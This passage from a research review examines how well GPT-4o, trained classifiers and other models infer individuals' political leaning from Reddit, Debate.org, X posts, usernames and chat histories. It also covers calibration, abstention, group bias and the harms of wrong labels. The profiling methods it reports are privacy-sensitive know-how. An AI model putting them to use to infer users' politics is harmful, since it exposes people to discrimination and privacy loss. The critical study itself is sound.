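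The most serious gap is the lack of a fine-tuned model. The Sentence-BERT classifiers learned a decision rule on top of fixed embeddings, much like the untuned version of RoBERTa in the test by Pelrine and colleagues, and fine-tuning improved that model by almost 11 percentage points. The users in that test were easier to classify, so the same gain isn't guaranteed here, but an improvement of 0.04 would erase GPT-4o's single-text lead on both sites. Results from a different task give some reason to expect such an improvement. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) found that all three fine-tuned models sorted terrorist attacks by type more accurately than all six zero-shot models. The language models in the comparison weren't the strongest available either, since its version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024.

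GPT-4o also failed to answer in the required format for 3.9% of the Debate.org texts and 2.6% of the Reddit texts. Lee and colleagues seem to have left these out of its scores. Replacing each missing answer with a coin flip would lower the Debate.org single-text score from 0.647 to about 0.641, which would erase most of the 0.007 lead on non-political texts.

A harder problem is that GPT-4o may have seen some of the test material in training. Debate.org was a public website where users' profiles named their parties, so if the training data included those pages, some of GPT-4o's correct answers could have come from memory. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate what the model infers from a text from what it learned in training. This is less of a problem for the Reddit results. GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023, and Lee and colleagues collected each user's most recent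 comments in or after September 2024. For active users, most of those comments would be too new for the model to have memorised. GPT-4o still beat the classifiers on Reddit, so memory is unlikely to explain its whole lead.

### Which topics and words reveal a person's leaning

GPT-4o did better on topics such as religion and economics than on sport or music. Lee and colleagues tested whether this was because the language of those topics is closer to the language of politics, or because the people who discuss them also discuss politics.

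They measured closeness of language by averaging the embeddings of all the texts in a topic and comparing the result with the average for politics. To measure the overlap in people, they used the Jaccard index

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|U_A\cap U_B|}{|U_A\cup U_B|}$$

where $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the sets of users who take part in topics $A$ and $B$. If 300 people debate religion, 500 debate politics and 200 of them do both, then 600 people take part in at least one, and the index is 200/600, or 0.33.

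Across Debate.org's 22 non-political topics, GPT-4o's user-level scores correlated with both closeness of language (0.57) and overlap in people (0.63), so each accounts for about a third or more of the variation between topics. The two explanations are hard to separate, because politically active people may bring political language into other topics. These correlations compare topics, so they don't measure how well the model does on someone who posts only about topics far from politics and stays away from political discussions, though either explanation would be reassuring for such a person.

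Lee and colleagues also looked for words that influenced GPT-4o's guesses, scoring each word by the model's average confidence across all the texts in a topic that contained it. Low-scoring words included "penny" in economics, "foods" in health, "space" in science and "car" in cars. High-scoring words included the expected "tax", "abortion" and "climate", but also "Tesla" in cars, "boomer" in entertainment and "Taylor Swift" in music. GPT-4o also labelled texts with high-scoring words more accurately.

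Some of these words are more common on one side. Lee and colleagues measured this with

$$\text{score}=\frac{r}{r+d}$$

where $r$ is the word's share of everything the Republicans wrote and $d$ is its share of everything the Democrats wrote. The result is 1 for a word that only Republicans use and 0 for one that only Democrats use. On Reddit, "EV", "Rivian" (a maker of electric trucks) and "Taylor Swift" were well towards the Democratic end. A trained classifier that counts words can pick up on such differences too, if it has enough examples.

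But debaters from both parties used many of the high-scoring words, such as "abortion" and "minimum wage", about equally often. Logistic regression on word counts would give "abortion" a weight near zero, because the word alone doesn't separate the parties. GPT-4o can use the rest of the sentence to work out whether the writer supports or opposes abortion. This probably explains why its lead was so much larger on political texts, where people tend to use the same words to argue for opposite things.

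The word scores are weaker evidence about "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift". A high score shows that GPT-4o was confident about texts containing the word, but those texts may have had other cues. For example, someone who mentions Tesla on Reddit may also complain about Elon Musk. Testing whether the word itself matters would require deleting or replacing it and seeing if GPT-4o's guess changes.

Timing may matter too, because car and music forums were probably more political than usual when Lee and colleagues retrieved the threads from which they picked their Reddit users. They did so on 14 September 2024, four days after Taylor Swift endorsed Kamala Harris for president and two months after Elon Musk endorsed Donald Trump.

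### How political were the non-political posts?

The scores on non-political text matter most for privacy, and on Reddit they depend on how GPT-4o sorted the forums. It made some odd choices, putting r/MarchAgainstNazis under society, r/AskLibertarians and r/Anarcho_Capitalism under philosophy, r/climateskeptics under science and r/FOXNEWS under news. Comments in all of these forums therefore counted as non-political. Correctly guessing the leaning of someone who posts in r/AskLibertarians does little to show that a model could do the same for someone who posts about gardening.

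It is also unclear whether the data still included comments from r/Conservative, the forum that defined the Republican label. Lee and colleagues say they removed all comments in r/Conservative and r/democrats before inferring anyone's leaning, but their list of the most frequent forums in each topic ranks r/Conservative first under politics. They may have compiled the list before removing the comments, but then r/democrats should probably be among the 20 forums listed too, and it isn't. If the r/Conservative comments stayed in the data, they would inflate the Reddit scores for political texts and for all texts together, for both the trained classifiers and GPT-4o. The non-political scores would be unaffected, because r/Conservative counted as political.

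Lee and colleagues expected some political posts to end up in the non-political group. They trained a separate classifier on half of the users' texts to recognise political ones, then removed every text it flagged from the other half's non-political posts. Most of the removed texts had received a confidence of 4 or 5, so the filter took out some of the strongest evidence.

| Non-political texts after filtering | GPT-4o, single text | GPT-4o, per user | Llama, single text | Llama, per user |
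|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate.org | 0.608 | 0.670 | 0.615 | 0.657 |
| Reddit | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.528 | 0.745 |

The user-level scores here use the maximum-confidence rule. GPT-4o's score on Reddit fell from 0.799 to 0.722, losing about a quarter of its advantage over random guessing. Llama scored slightly higher than GPT-4o at user level on Reddit, even though it was barely better than chance on single texts.

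The filter made many mistakes, particularly on Reddit, where its macro F1 at telling political texts from non-political ones was 0.67, compared with 0.80 on Debate.org. It had also learned what counts as political from the same topic labels that put r/MarchAgainstNazis under society. Some political comments must have survived, so 0.722 is probably too high for posts with no politics in them. But the filter would have to have missed a large number of comments to explain the whole margin above 0.5, and the score was still 0.670 on Debate.org, where the filter was better and users stated their own party.

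## Does the result hold against stronger classifiers and on other material?

Large language models have also sometimes beaten fine-tuned classifiers, but only on single messages and news items. On other kinds of political text, RoBERTa fine-tuned on up to a thousand labelled examples usually does at least as well as GPT-4o. Lee and colleagues seem to have published the only comparison with one guess per person, but it didn't include a fine-tuned model. It is therefore still unknown which method is better at inferring an ordinary user's leaning from their whole posting history.

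### Single messages by politicians

The best-known result, also one of the oldest, comes from *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (Törnberg, 2024). Törnberg gave GPT-4 single Twitter messages by politicians in 11 countries and asked which of the country's two largest parties the writer belonged to. The sample had 500 messages for most countries, all from the two months before an election, and excluded retweets, replies, messages with links and anything under 100 characters. Törnberg told the model the country, the parties and the dates, and instructed it to make its best guess if a message didn't contain enough information.

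The trained classifiers were naive Bayes on word counts and a fine-tuned BERT, the model that RoBERTa improved on. Both learned from 10,000 labelled messages per country. For the United States, ten online workers and three researchers with PhDs in political science or a related field also labelled every message.

| Method | Accuracy on American messages |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 93.4% |
| Experts, majority of three | 86.0% |
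| Online workers, most common answer of ten | 85.4% |
| Experts, individual average | 83.0% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 80.8% |
| Online workers, individual average | 80.4% |
| Naive Bayes | 79.2% |

GPT-4 was also the most accurate method in the other ten countries, although its lead wasn't significant in all of them. Every method did worst in Sweden, where politicians on Twitter mostly stick to personal topics.

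The results outside English-speaking countries may understate how well BERT can do. Törnberg names only one version of it, which was trained on English and would do poorly on Polish or Turkish. The American result doesn't have this problem, and BERT's score of 80.8% is normal for a fine-tuned model on this kind of text. In *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, Volf and Simko (2025) fine-tuned DeBERTa, a newer and larger relative of BERT, which was 82.1% accurate on a different set of American politicians' tweets. BERT's 80.8% may even be too high, because Törnberg kept the test messages out of the training data but not other messages by the same politicians, so BERT could learn their habits.

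Törnberg also read through the errors. Both trained classifiers mislabelled a message that accused Mike Pence and Donald Trump of holding "superspreader" events while Wisconsin's hospitals filled up. None of the words is specific to one party, but a Republican would be unlikely to describe a Trump rally that way, and GPT-4 answered correctly. GPT-4 also correctly attributed a message about Down Syndrome Awareness Month to a Republican, while two of the three experts and eight of the ten workers guessed that a Democrat had written it. When asked for a reason, GPT-4 mentioned opposition to abortion. Törnberg warns that such explanations may be rationalisations after the fact, so they are poor evidence of how the model arrived at its answer.

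### Did GPT-4 already know the messages?

Politicians' tweets are public and widely quoted. GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021, about ten months after the American tweets were written. If the training data included some of these tweets with their authors' names, GPT-4 could have recalled the authors' party instead of inferring it.

The model might recognise a tweet's author from news coverage, even if it hasn't memorised the tweet word for word. In another message that both trained classifiers got wrong, a senator describes making Republicans turn up for a quorum call and then forcing the Senate into closed session. News reports at the time named the senator as Chuck Schumer, so a model trained on them might identify him as the author. That is a reasonable way to label a politician's message, but it won't work for a Reddit user who has never been in the news.

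The scores leave room for some recognition of this kind. Törnberg says that a significant share of the messages is nearly impossible to guess, such as birthday wishes to staff. If a share $s$ of the messages were pure coin flips and a method got all the others right, its accuracy would be

$$A = 1-\frac{s}{2}$$

GPT-4 could reach 93.4% accuracy only if no more than about 13% of the messages had to be classified by guessing, with even odds of being right. The experts' 86% would allow 28%. Either many bland messages contain cues that political scientists miss, or GPT-4's training data gave it some information about where the messages came from, or both. The article reports no test that would distinguish these explanations. A test could compare GPT-4's accuracy on messages from before and after the end of its training data, or give it the first half of a message and check whether it can reproduce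 the rest.

Törnberg ran a similar analysis on randomly chosen users to verify that GPT-4 did about as well on people whose party isn't public, but the article gives no figures for it. Memory is less of a worry in Lee and colleagues' Reddit test, where GPT-4o scored much lower, but those texts were also much less political than politicians' tweets before an election.

### News articles and videos

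Research on news shows how much a language model can gain from knowing the source. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025) classified news articles and YouTube videos, rather than people, as liberal, neutral or conservative. The article labels came from Ad Fontes and AllSides, which rate news for political bias, and the video labels came from the politics of the Twitter users who shared the videos.

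GPT-4o classified each item with either no examples or up to 12 chosen for that item. A program ranked the labelled items by how well they covered the new item's content, then took equal numbers from the three classes. For a headline about a banned COVID-19 video, it picked other headlines about COVID-19, several of which also mentioned Facebook or Twitter. The trained classifier, RoBERTa, was fine-tuned on 26,000 to 49,000 labelled items per dataset. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

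| Input | Method | YouTube | Ad Fontes | AllSides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Title | GPT-4o, no examples | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Title | GPT-4o, 12 examples | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Title and source | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Title and source | GPT-4o, no examples | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Title and source | GPT-4o, 12 examples | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
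| Source only | GPT-4o, no examples | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The last row shows that GPT-4o was 88% accurate on AllSides when given only the name of the outlet, much better than when given only the title. It associates outlets with political leanings, such as Fox News with conservatism, and this causes errors when an item's leaning differs from its outlet's. The YouTube test set had 21 liberal or neutral videos from conservative channels. GPT-4o labelled 45% of them correctly from the title alone, but none when it was also given the channel's name. For example, it changed its label for "The yule log Christmas tradition" from neutral to conservative when told that the video came from Fox News.

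GPT-4o's large lead on Ad Fontes is weaker evidence than it looks, because something probably went wrong with RoBERTa there. After training on more than 33,000 articles, RoBERTa was barely better than random guessing on titles. Given the title and source, it scored 0.44, while a much simpler neural network scored 0.62. On AllSides titles, RoBERTa performed about as well as GPT-4o given no examples.

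Fine-tuned models can do much better than this when given an article's text. Volf and Simko fine-tuned POLITICS, the version of RoBERTa trained on news, on fewer than 2,000 articles rated by AllSides. It scored an F1 of 0.81 on other articles from the same collection. But many of those would have come from the same outlets as the training articles, so POLITICS may also have learned to recognise outlets by their style.

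### Opinions about Biden and Trump

In *Stay Tuned*, Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025) tested whether fine-tuning could improve a large language model, GPT-4o, although on a different task. They estimated the stance of single tweets towards Joe Biden or Donald Trump, on a scale from −1 to 1. Stance is related to political leaning, but someone who criticises Biden may do so from the left.

Their first dataset has 20,442 tweets by members of Congress from around the 2020 election. They assumed that members support their own party's candidate and oppose the other one. GPT-4o's scores, without fine-tuning, correlated with these assumed positions at 0.80 for tweets about Biden and 0.89 for tweets about Trump. The researchers' own scores for a sample of 200 tweets correlated with party at 0.87. GPT-4o was already about as good as a careful human reader, so a stronger classifier wouldn't gain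 much on this material.

The second dataset has 626 tweets, each by a different ordinary user, which two people scored by hand. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the average of theirs. Without further training, the smaller models reached at most 0.54, on tweets that mentioned only Biden. The users were ordinary in that they weren't politicians, but all the tweets mention a presidential candidate and the sample leans towards people who tweet a lot.

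Griswold and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 hand-scored tweets per candidate. Fine-tuned GPT-4o performed best in both datasets, but its gains on ordinary users' tweets were modest, and in several cases it wasn't significantly better than GPT-4o with four examples in the instruction. The smaller models did not improve significantly with the hand-scored tweets. DeBERTa did improve on ordinary users' tweets after training on thousands of politicians' tweets labelled only by party, so the larger dataset helped it more even though it matched the task less closely.

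### When labelled examples let a small model catch up

Wang, Qu and Ye (2024), in *Selecting Between BERT and GPT for Text Classification in Political Science Research*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 200, 500 and 1,000 labelled examples and compared it with GPT-4o, which got zero, one or two examples per class. The models had to sort news items by whether the economic news was good or bad, and passages from manifestos, speeches and policy announcements by topic. None of the five tasks is about political leaning.

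| Task | RoBERTa-large, accuracy | GPT-4o, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Economic news, 2 classes | 71.1% with 200 examples, 73.9% with 1,000 | 70.2% with none, about 74% with two per class |
| Party manifestos, 8 topics | 53.9% with 200 | 48.8% at best |
| New Zealand parliamentary speeches, 8 topics | 57.6% with 500 | about 42% at best |
| COVID-19 measures, 20 types | 55.3% with 200, 65.7% with 500, 71.3% with 1,000 | 65.8% |
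| State of the Union speeches, 22 topics | about 59% with 500 to 1,000 | 50.9% with none, 59.0% with examples |

Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is most competitive on easy tasks with few classes. That doesn't fit the table very well, since GPT-4o was competitive on the two tasks with the most classes and did badly on the two with eight classes.

The number of examples per class probably explains part of this. If 200 examples are spread over 22 topics, the rarest topics get only a couple each, which isn't enough for RoBERTa to learn them. How clear a label's meaning is from its name probably matters too. A curfew is easy to recognise, but deciding which passages belong under "Fabric of Society" requires the researchers' coding rules. RoBERTa can learn those rules from labelled examples, whereas GPT-4o has little information beyond the name.

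The labels "Republican" and "Democrat" need almost no explanation, which favours the language model. But there are only two classes, and labelled users are easy to collect from profiles or partisan forums. A fine-tuned model would therefore probably close much of the gap on Reddit or Debate.org, at least when tested on users from the same site.

A few hundred more training examples don't always help, though. *Comparative Insights from 12 Machine Learning Models in Extracting Economic Ideology* (2025) reports results for POLITICS fine-tuned to label manifesto sentences as economically left-wing, right-wing or neutral. With 1,000 training sentences instead of 700, the model's F1 score rose from 0.61 to 0.67 for left-wing sentences but fell from 0.54 to 0.39 for right-wing ones.

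### New sources and new years

A fine-tuned model often loses much of its advantage on texts from a collection it wasn't trained on. Volf and Simko fine-tuned models on one collection of political texts at a time and tested them on the others. RoBERTa trained on politicians' tweets scored an F1 of 0.74 on more tweets from the same collection and averaged 0.58 on the other collections. When trained on descriptions of political podcasts, it scored 0.996 on more of those descriptions but averaged 0.45 on the other collections, which is worse than a coin flip. It had probably learned to recognise the podcasts, whose episode descriptions tend to repeat the same phrases.

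Training on more varied texts helps. DeBERTa scored 0.71 on politicians' tweets when it was trained on nine collections without any such tweets, and 0.82 when its training data included some. Even 0.71 slightly overstates how well it would do on a new site, because Volf and Simko used examples from the left-out collection to choose the best version of the model. Someone without any labelled users from the new site couldn't do that.

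These collections differ in style and period, so the results don't show how much of the loss is due to time. Time would matter, though, because a word-count classifier trained in 2012 would give a high weight to #obamacare and none to politicians who became known later, and it would need retraining with new labels.

Language models go out of date too. GPT-4o's training data ends before Elon Musk endorsed Trump, so it might still read praise for Tesla as a sign of a Democrat. Adding some of the missing facts to the instruction is much less work than labelling new users. The best evidence that language models transfer well is Törnberg's study of 11 countries, in which only the country, parties and dates in GPT-4's instruction had to change. Volf and Simko didn't test a large language model, so there is no direct comparison of how much worse each method does on the same unfamiliar texts.

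### What a stronger model could improve

All of these comparisons use models from 2024 or earlier. There seems to be no published test of how well a 2026 model, or a fine-tuned large language model, infers the leaning of whole users. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026) is the closest, testing nine models on 34 political science tasks, such as identifying a text's stance, tone or topic. The top four models had similar average F1 scores: 0.668 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.660 for GPT-5.5, 0.648 for Gemma 4 31B, which ran on a laptop, and 0.647 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The test included neither GPT-4o nor any trained classifiers, so we can't tell from it how much language models have improved since 2024 or whether their lead over trained classifiers has grown. Four quite different models all scored around 0.65, so the labels and texts are probably limiting the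 scores, although the models could also share weaknesses.

The text sets a limit that no model can beat. Let $p(x)$ be the share of Republicans among all the people who might write a text $x$. The best possible accuracy, averaged over texts, is

$$A^{*}=\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(p(x),\,1-p(x)\right)\right]$$

If 60 out of 100 people who would write the post about the truck and the camping trip are Republicans, the best answer is "Republican", which is wrong 40% of the time, so accuracy on that post alone is limited to 60%. A stronger model can get closer to this limit by catching sarcasm or recognising an obscure reference, but raising the limit requires more information, such as other posts by the same person.

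Wrong labels lower the measured score even when the model's answers are right. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong and the model's own errors are unrelated to those mistakes, a model with true accuracy $a$ will appear to have an accuracy of

$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

If 8% of the labels are wrong, a model that classifies 80% of people correctly scores 75%, and a perfect model scores 92%. Label errors may have similarly lowered GPT-4o's score on Haroon and colleagues' YouTube data. It agreed with an expert's judgement on 79% of a sample of 561 videos, but reached at most 74% accuracy against the labels based on sharing.

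A classifier trained on proxy labels can partly get around this, because it learns to predict the proxy. On Reddit, it could learn what kind of person comments in r/Conservative, including any habits that have nothing to do with voting Republican. Its score would then rise even if it were no better at identifying Republicans. To find out how much stronger models could improve on the result, researchers could ask users for their party, test several newer models and some human readers on the same posts, and see where the scores level off.

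## How often would the guess be right for an ordinary person?

A language model that has to pick a side would be wrong about many ordinary people, because many lean neither way. If 40% of users lean neither way and the model is right about 80% of the others, only 48% of its labels are correct. Letting the model decline helps only if it can detect when the evidence is weak. In the closest thing to a direct test, GPT-4o chose among three options and matched people's own survey answers 59% of the time, which may be no better than labeling everyone a moderate.

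### From a test score to a person

Lee and colleagues tested only users who had named a party or were well liked in a partisan forum. GPT-4o's score of about 0.8 on Reddit therefore measures how well it tells Republicans from Democrats when every user is one or the other, which nobody knows in advance about an ordinary user.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 300 lean left, 300 lean right and 400 lean neither way. A model that must choose a side for everyone and labels 80% of the partisans correctly gives 480 correct labels out of 1,000. If the model may decline to answer and labels only 300 users, 250 of them partisans, and it labels 90% of those partisans correctly, it gives 225 correct labels out of 300.

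| | Must choose a side | May decline |
|---|---|---|
| Users who get a label | 1,000 | 300 |
| Correct labels | 480 | 225 |
| Partisans put on the wrong side | 120 | 25 |
| People with no side who are given one | 400 | 50 |
| Share of labels that are correct | 48% | 75% |

The last row is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{share correct}=q\times a$$

where $q$ is the share of labelled people who have a side and $a$ is the model's accuracy on those people. Declining raises $a$ from 0.80 to 0.90, but most of the improvement comes from $q$, which rises from 0.60 to 0.83. A model that never confused left and right would still be correct only 60% of the time if it had to label everyone. The price of declining is that 350 of the 600 partisans get no label, which they may well prefer.

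The figure of 400 people with no leaning is a reasonable guess. About 38% of the voters in Barberá's large sample were registered with neither party, but the share with no leaning is probably smaller. If it were 10%, a model forced to choose a side would be correct 72% of the time. However, 80% accuracy is a high estimate for people who rarely discuss politics. Trained classifiers more typically reach 65% on users who don't state a party, and at that accuracy, keeping the original 400, the model would be correct 39% of the time instead of 48%.

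### Letting the model answer "Unsure"

In *F*** You Biden*, Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, whether posts on X from the 2024 American election were closer to Democratic or Republican views. They told it to answer "Unsure" if a post was ambiguous or contained too little information. Two people labelled 384 of the posts and settled their disagreements by discussion. The model's macro F1 against their labels was 0.733.

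The team also checked 384 replies, where the model had to label the person replying. Its input included the original post and the replier's profile text.

| Label | Precision, posts | Recall, posts | Precision, replies | Recall, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Republican | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Unsure | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.81 |

On posts, "Unsure" was the weakest class. The model gave a party to 43% of the posts that the human readers couldn't place. It was more cautious on replies. About 95% of its party labels there were correct, but the readers assigned a side to roughly half of the replies it called "Unsure". The profiles probably explain much of the difference, since some of them name a party. The instruction is unlikely to explain it, because it told the model that most people in the data had political leanings and that its job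 was to detect them.

These figures don't apply directly to ordinary people. Singh and colleagues used posts that contained election keywords, which made them far more political than most people's timelines. The readers also judged the posts by their text, so a post they marked "Unsure" could easily have come from a committed Republican.

Models also differ in how readily they decline. *Polistemics* (2026) tested how they answer political questions from supplied evidence. When the evidence was missing, a GPT model always abstained, while Qwen and Claude usually pointed out the gap and then answered anyway from their training. When the evidence was vague or contradictory, models often answered confidently without mentioning the problem. A vague posting history is similar evidence, although the questions weren't about users' own politics.

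### Is the model's confidence any guide?

Another option is to ask the model for a confidence score and discard every guess that scores below a threshold. Researchers call this selective prediction, and coverage is the share of cases that still get a guess. In the example above, coverage is 30%.

The method depends on confidence rising with accuracy, as it did in Lee and colleagues' data. GPT-4o's F1 on single texts rose from about 0.5, no better than chance, at its lowest confidence to above 0.8 at its highest. The confidence scores are therefore useful for sorting guesses and for weighting them when combining several texts, but they don't show how likely a particular label is to be right.

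For that, the model has to be calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when it gives 90% as its confidence. The usual measure sorts guesses into bins by confidence and computes

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\right|$$

where ECE stands for expected calibration error, $n_b$ is the number of guesses in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, and the other two terms are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. If a model gives 100 guesses a confidence of 90% and 70 of them are right, its calibration error is 0.20.

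Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, measured how closely stated confidence matched accuracy for 19 language models on social science tasks such as identifying stance, ideology and empathy. They compared the models with Jev, a commercial model that outputs a probability for each permitted label instead of writing text. Jev's median calibration error across tasks was 0.157. Sixteen of the language models did worse, so their stated confidence was off by more than 15 percentage points on a typical task. The other three, all Claude models, did better than Jev, and the best had a median error of 0.066.

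A model that is well calibrated on one task may be poorly calibrated on another. When Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, its accuracy was 0.815 on the median task but only 0.383 on the empathy task, barely above the 0.371 base rate that Ibrahim and Zaki report. Using a confidence threshold for political leaning therefore requires testing it on that task.

Accuracy has also improved little on their ideology task. The best of the 19 current models scored a macro F1 of 0.653 at sorting short passages into three classes. In an earlier study of the same passages, GPT-4 scored 0.600 and a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 0.648.

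*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a program that profiles Reddit users. Its accuracy rose from 85% at the lowest confidence score to 100% at the two highest. But these figures cover personal attributes of all kinds, and the program's guesses were checked against human judgement, not the users' own answers.

The research lacks a test of how confident models are about people who favor neither party. A model might confidently label an independent as Republican because they complain about taxes. Even a model that is perfectly calibrated on partisans would be overconfident on a population that includes people who favor neither party. If it is right about 90% of the partisans it labels, but one in six of the people it labels favors neither party, only 75% of its labels are correct.

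### Guessing from a username

A language model with web access can try to infer an ordinary person's politics without anyone collecting their posts first. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave such models only usernames on X and asked for each user's age, gender, social class and political orientation.

The study started with 48 fake accounts, one for each combination of four age groups, two genders, three social classes and two political sides. GPT-4o wrote the posts, which made the accounts' politics obvious. One conservative account posted "Pro-faith, pro-family, pro-freedom", and one liberal account announced its first protest. X suspended 21 of the accounts, which left 27 to analyse.

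With the team's final instruction, GPT-4o guessed political leaning correctly 48% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 and a browsing version of Llama each did so 52% of the time. A coin flip would score 50%. Llama got every conservative account wrong. With so few accounts, the margin of error is nearly 20 points either way, so the differences between models are too small to show that one is better.

Accuracy on politics was about the same for suspended accounts, which show only a name and a picture. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the models may have relied on those two cues, and they warn of bias against accounts with little activity. A simpler possible explanation is that the models never read most of the posts. In the team's pilot tests, most models needed 24 to 48 hours to pick up new posts, but the fake accounts were public for only 24 hours. The models still guessed, though the instruction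 gave them no option to decline.

The second test used real people who, in a 2018 online survey, had shared their usernames and placed themselves on a five-point scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Most lived outside the United States, with 43% of the original sample in Britain. The team found 1,384 accounts still active and merged the three middle answers into one class, "moderate". GPT-4o chose the right class out of three 59% of the time and o3 42% of the time.

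Random guessing would be right a third of the time, but it is a weak baseline here because the merged "moderate" class covers three of the five possible answers. That class may well contain more than 59% of the participants, in which case always answering "moderate" would have been right more often than GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's accuracy also depended on how the team identified the person, falling from 59% with a username to 34% with a link to the profile. It did significantly worse on conservatives than on liberals or moderates. Some of the errors may be due to the survey's age, since it was about seven years old and people change their minds.

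### Countries with more parties

The username test pools people from several countries, and there is little other evidence on ordinary users outside the United States. Törnberg's study of 11 countries covered politicians from the two largest parties in each. Asking the same two-party question about ordinary users would mislabel every supporter of a smaller party.

Guessing among more parties requires accurate information about what each one stands for. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark, the best models correctly classified 67% of 4,788 policy positions held by 64 parties. Models can also get the parties' popularity wrong. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) describes a study in which von der Heyde and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to predict individual votes in Germany's 2017 election. The model overestimated support for the Greens and for Die Linke, a left-wing party, even though its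 input included each voter's party identification, which is usually more informative than someone's posts.

*Regional and Temporal Patterns of Partisan Polarization during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports a higher figure, a macro F1 of 0.91 for a trained classifier on five Canadian parties. The classifier learned from users with political keywords in their profiles, so its score has the same weakness as the high American ones. Better tests will need better data, but *Affective Polarization Amongst Swedish Politicians* (2025) notes that multiparty countries lack many of the ready-made datasets that American researchers use.

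### Whose leaning does the model get wrong?

Accurate totals can hide errors about individuals. If a model mistakes ten Republicans for Democrats and ten Democrats for Republicans, the errors cancel out in the totals, but 20 people have the wrong label. Such errors could also be hidden in the results of *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025), which used GPT-4o to infer how X users would vote in the 2024 presidential election. After statistical adjustment, its final poll of just over 1,000 users picked the right winner in 50 of 51 state contests.

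The errors didn't cancel out for Hispanic voters. Conventional polls showed the gap between the parties in their vote moving 18.9 points towards the Republicans since 2020, but GPT-4o's guesses implied a move of only 1.1 points. Cerina suspects that the model labelled some right-leaning Hispanic users as white, or guessed that users wouldn't vote Republican because they belonged to a minority. Checking this would require the users' own survey answers, which Cerina recommends collecting in future work.

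Such assumptions can be strong even when a model has no posts to read. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models to invent profiles of people, given only a name or a gender, race or age group. Most of the invented people were liberal and very few were neutral. Baby Boomers were the main exception. When the instruction named that generation, Llama made 100% of them conservative, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 90% and Command R+ 78%, but GPT-4o-mini only 18%. Command R+ also made 60% of the white people conservative, but none of the Black people.

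When a model judges a real person instead of inventing one, that person's posts give it more to work with. But if the posts contain few clues, the model may have to rely mostly on the person's group membership. The most accurate guess for each member is then the party that most of the group supports, so the model misjudges the members who don't support that party.

Models may also exaggerate the differences between groups. *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science* (2024) found that GPT-4o overstated how strongly gender, race, age and education were related to voting in 2020. In *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025), most models overstated the differences between Republicans' and Democrats' views more than human guessers did.

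The evidence on language, dialect and religion is thinner. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash took a more right-wing and authoritarian stance when prompted in French. So the language of a text can shift a model's political output, but this doesn't show that the model would misjudge French speakers. There seems to be no published test that changes only a writer's dialect or religion and checks whether the inferred party changes. A researcher could easily run one, for example by replacing "church" with "mosque" in the post about the truck and the camping trip and comparing the answers.

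### What a wrong label can do

An employer who avoids hiring Democrats will also reject a Republican whom a model has labelled a Democrat. The harm doesn't depend on the label being correct, so low accuracy doesn't protect the people labelled. In the example with 1,000 users, the more careful model still labels 75 people wrongly, including 50 who supported neither party.

Disputing the label may also mean giving up privacy, because the obvious way to correct it is to reveal one's actual leaning. Many people will never be able to dispute it because they won't know it exists. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) warns that chatbot users may be unaware that a model is profiling them and changing its answers to match, and that models often fall back on stereotypes when the cues are ambiguous.

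## Do assistants infer political leaning from conversations, and does it change their answers?

When asked, assistants can guess a user's political leaning from ordinary conversations, with mixed accuracy. Information about a user also changes some of the political answers they give. In a test on real accounts just before the 2026 midterm elections, turning on ChatGPT's memory moved its answers slightly towards the user's own party. The test couldn't distinguish users who had stated their leaning from those whose leaning ChatGPT had inferred.

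### What people write to an assistant

People write to an assistant to get something done, so their requests contain less opinion than posts or debates do. The owner of the broken truck would ask for a polite email questioning the $900 repair bill, then for a campsite close enough to get back in time for church. These requests contain many of the same cues as a post would. Some of the text may not reflect the user's own views. For example, a student who asks for an essay in favour of gun control may have been assigned that side.

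Chat histories make up for this by being long. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of more than a thousand people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, a total of 1.24 million messages. That is roughly a thousand messages per person, ten times the maximum that Lee and colleagues used from Reddit. A language model found personal information in 34.5% of the messages. Of those, it classified 25% under jobs and education but only 1.5% under political views, which is about one in 190 of all messages. The political count may still be too high, because Zaman and Garimella instructed the model to assume that whatever users ask about concerns themselves.

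Chats are also private, so people have less reason to hold back. Because chats are tied to an account, an assistant's operator often already has the user's name, whereas an outsider who infers how an anonymous Reddit user votes still has to find out who that user is.

### How a chat becomes a memory

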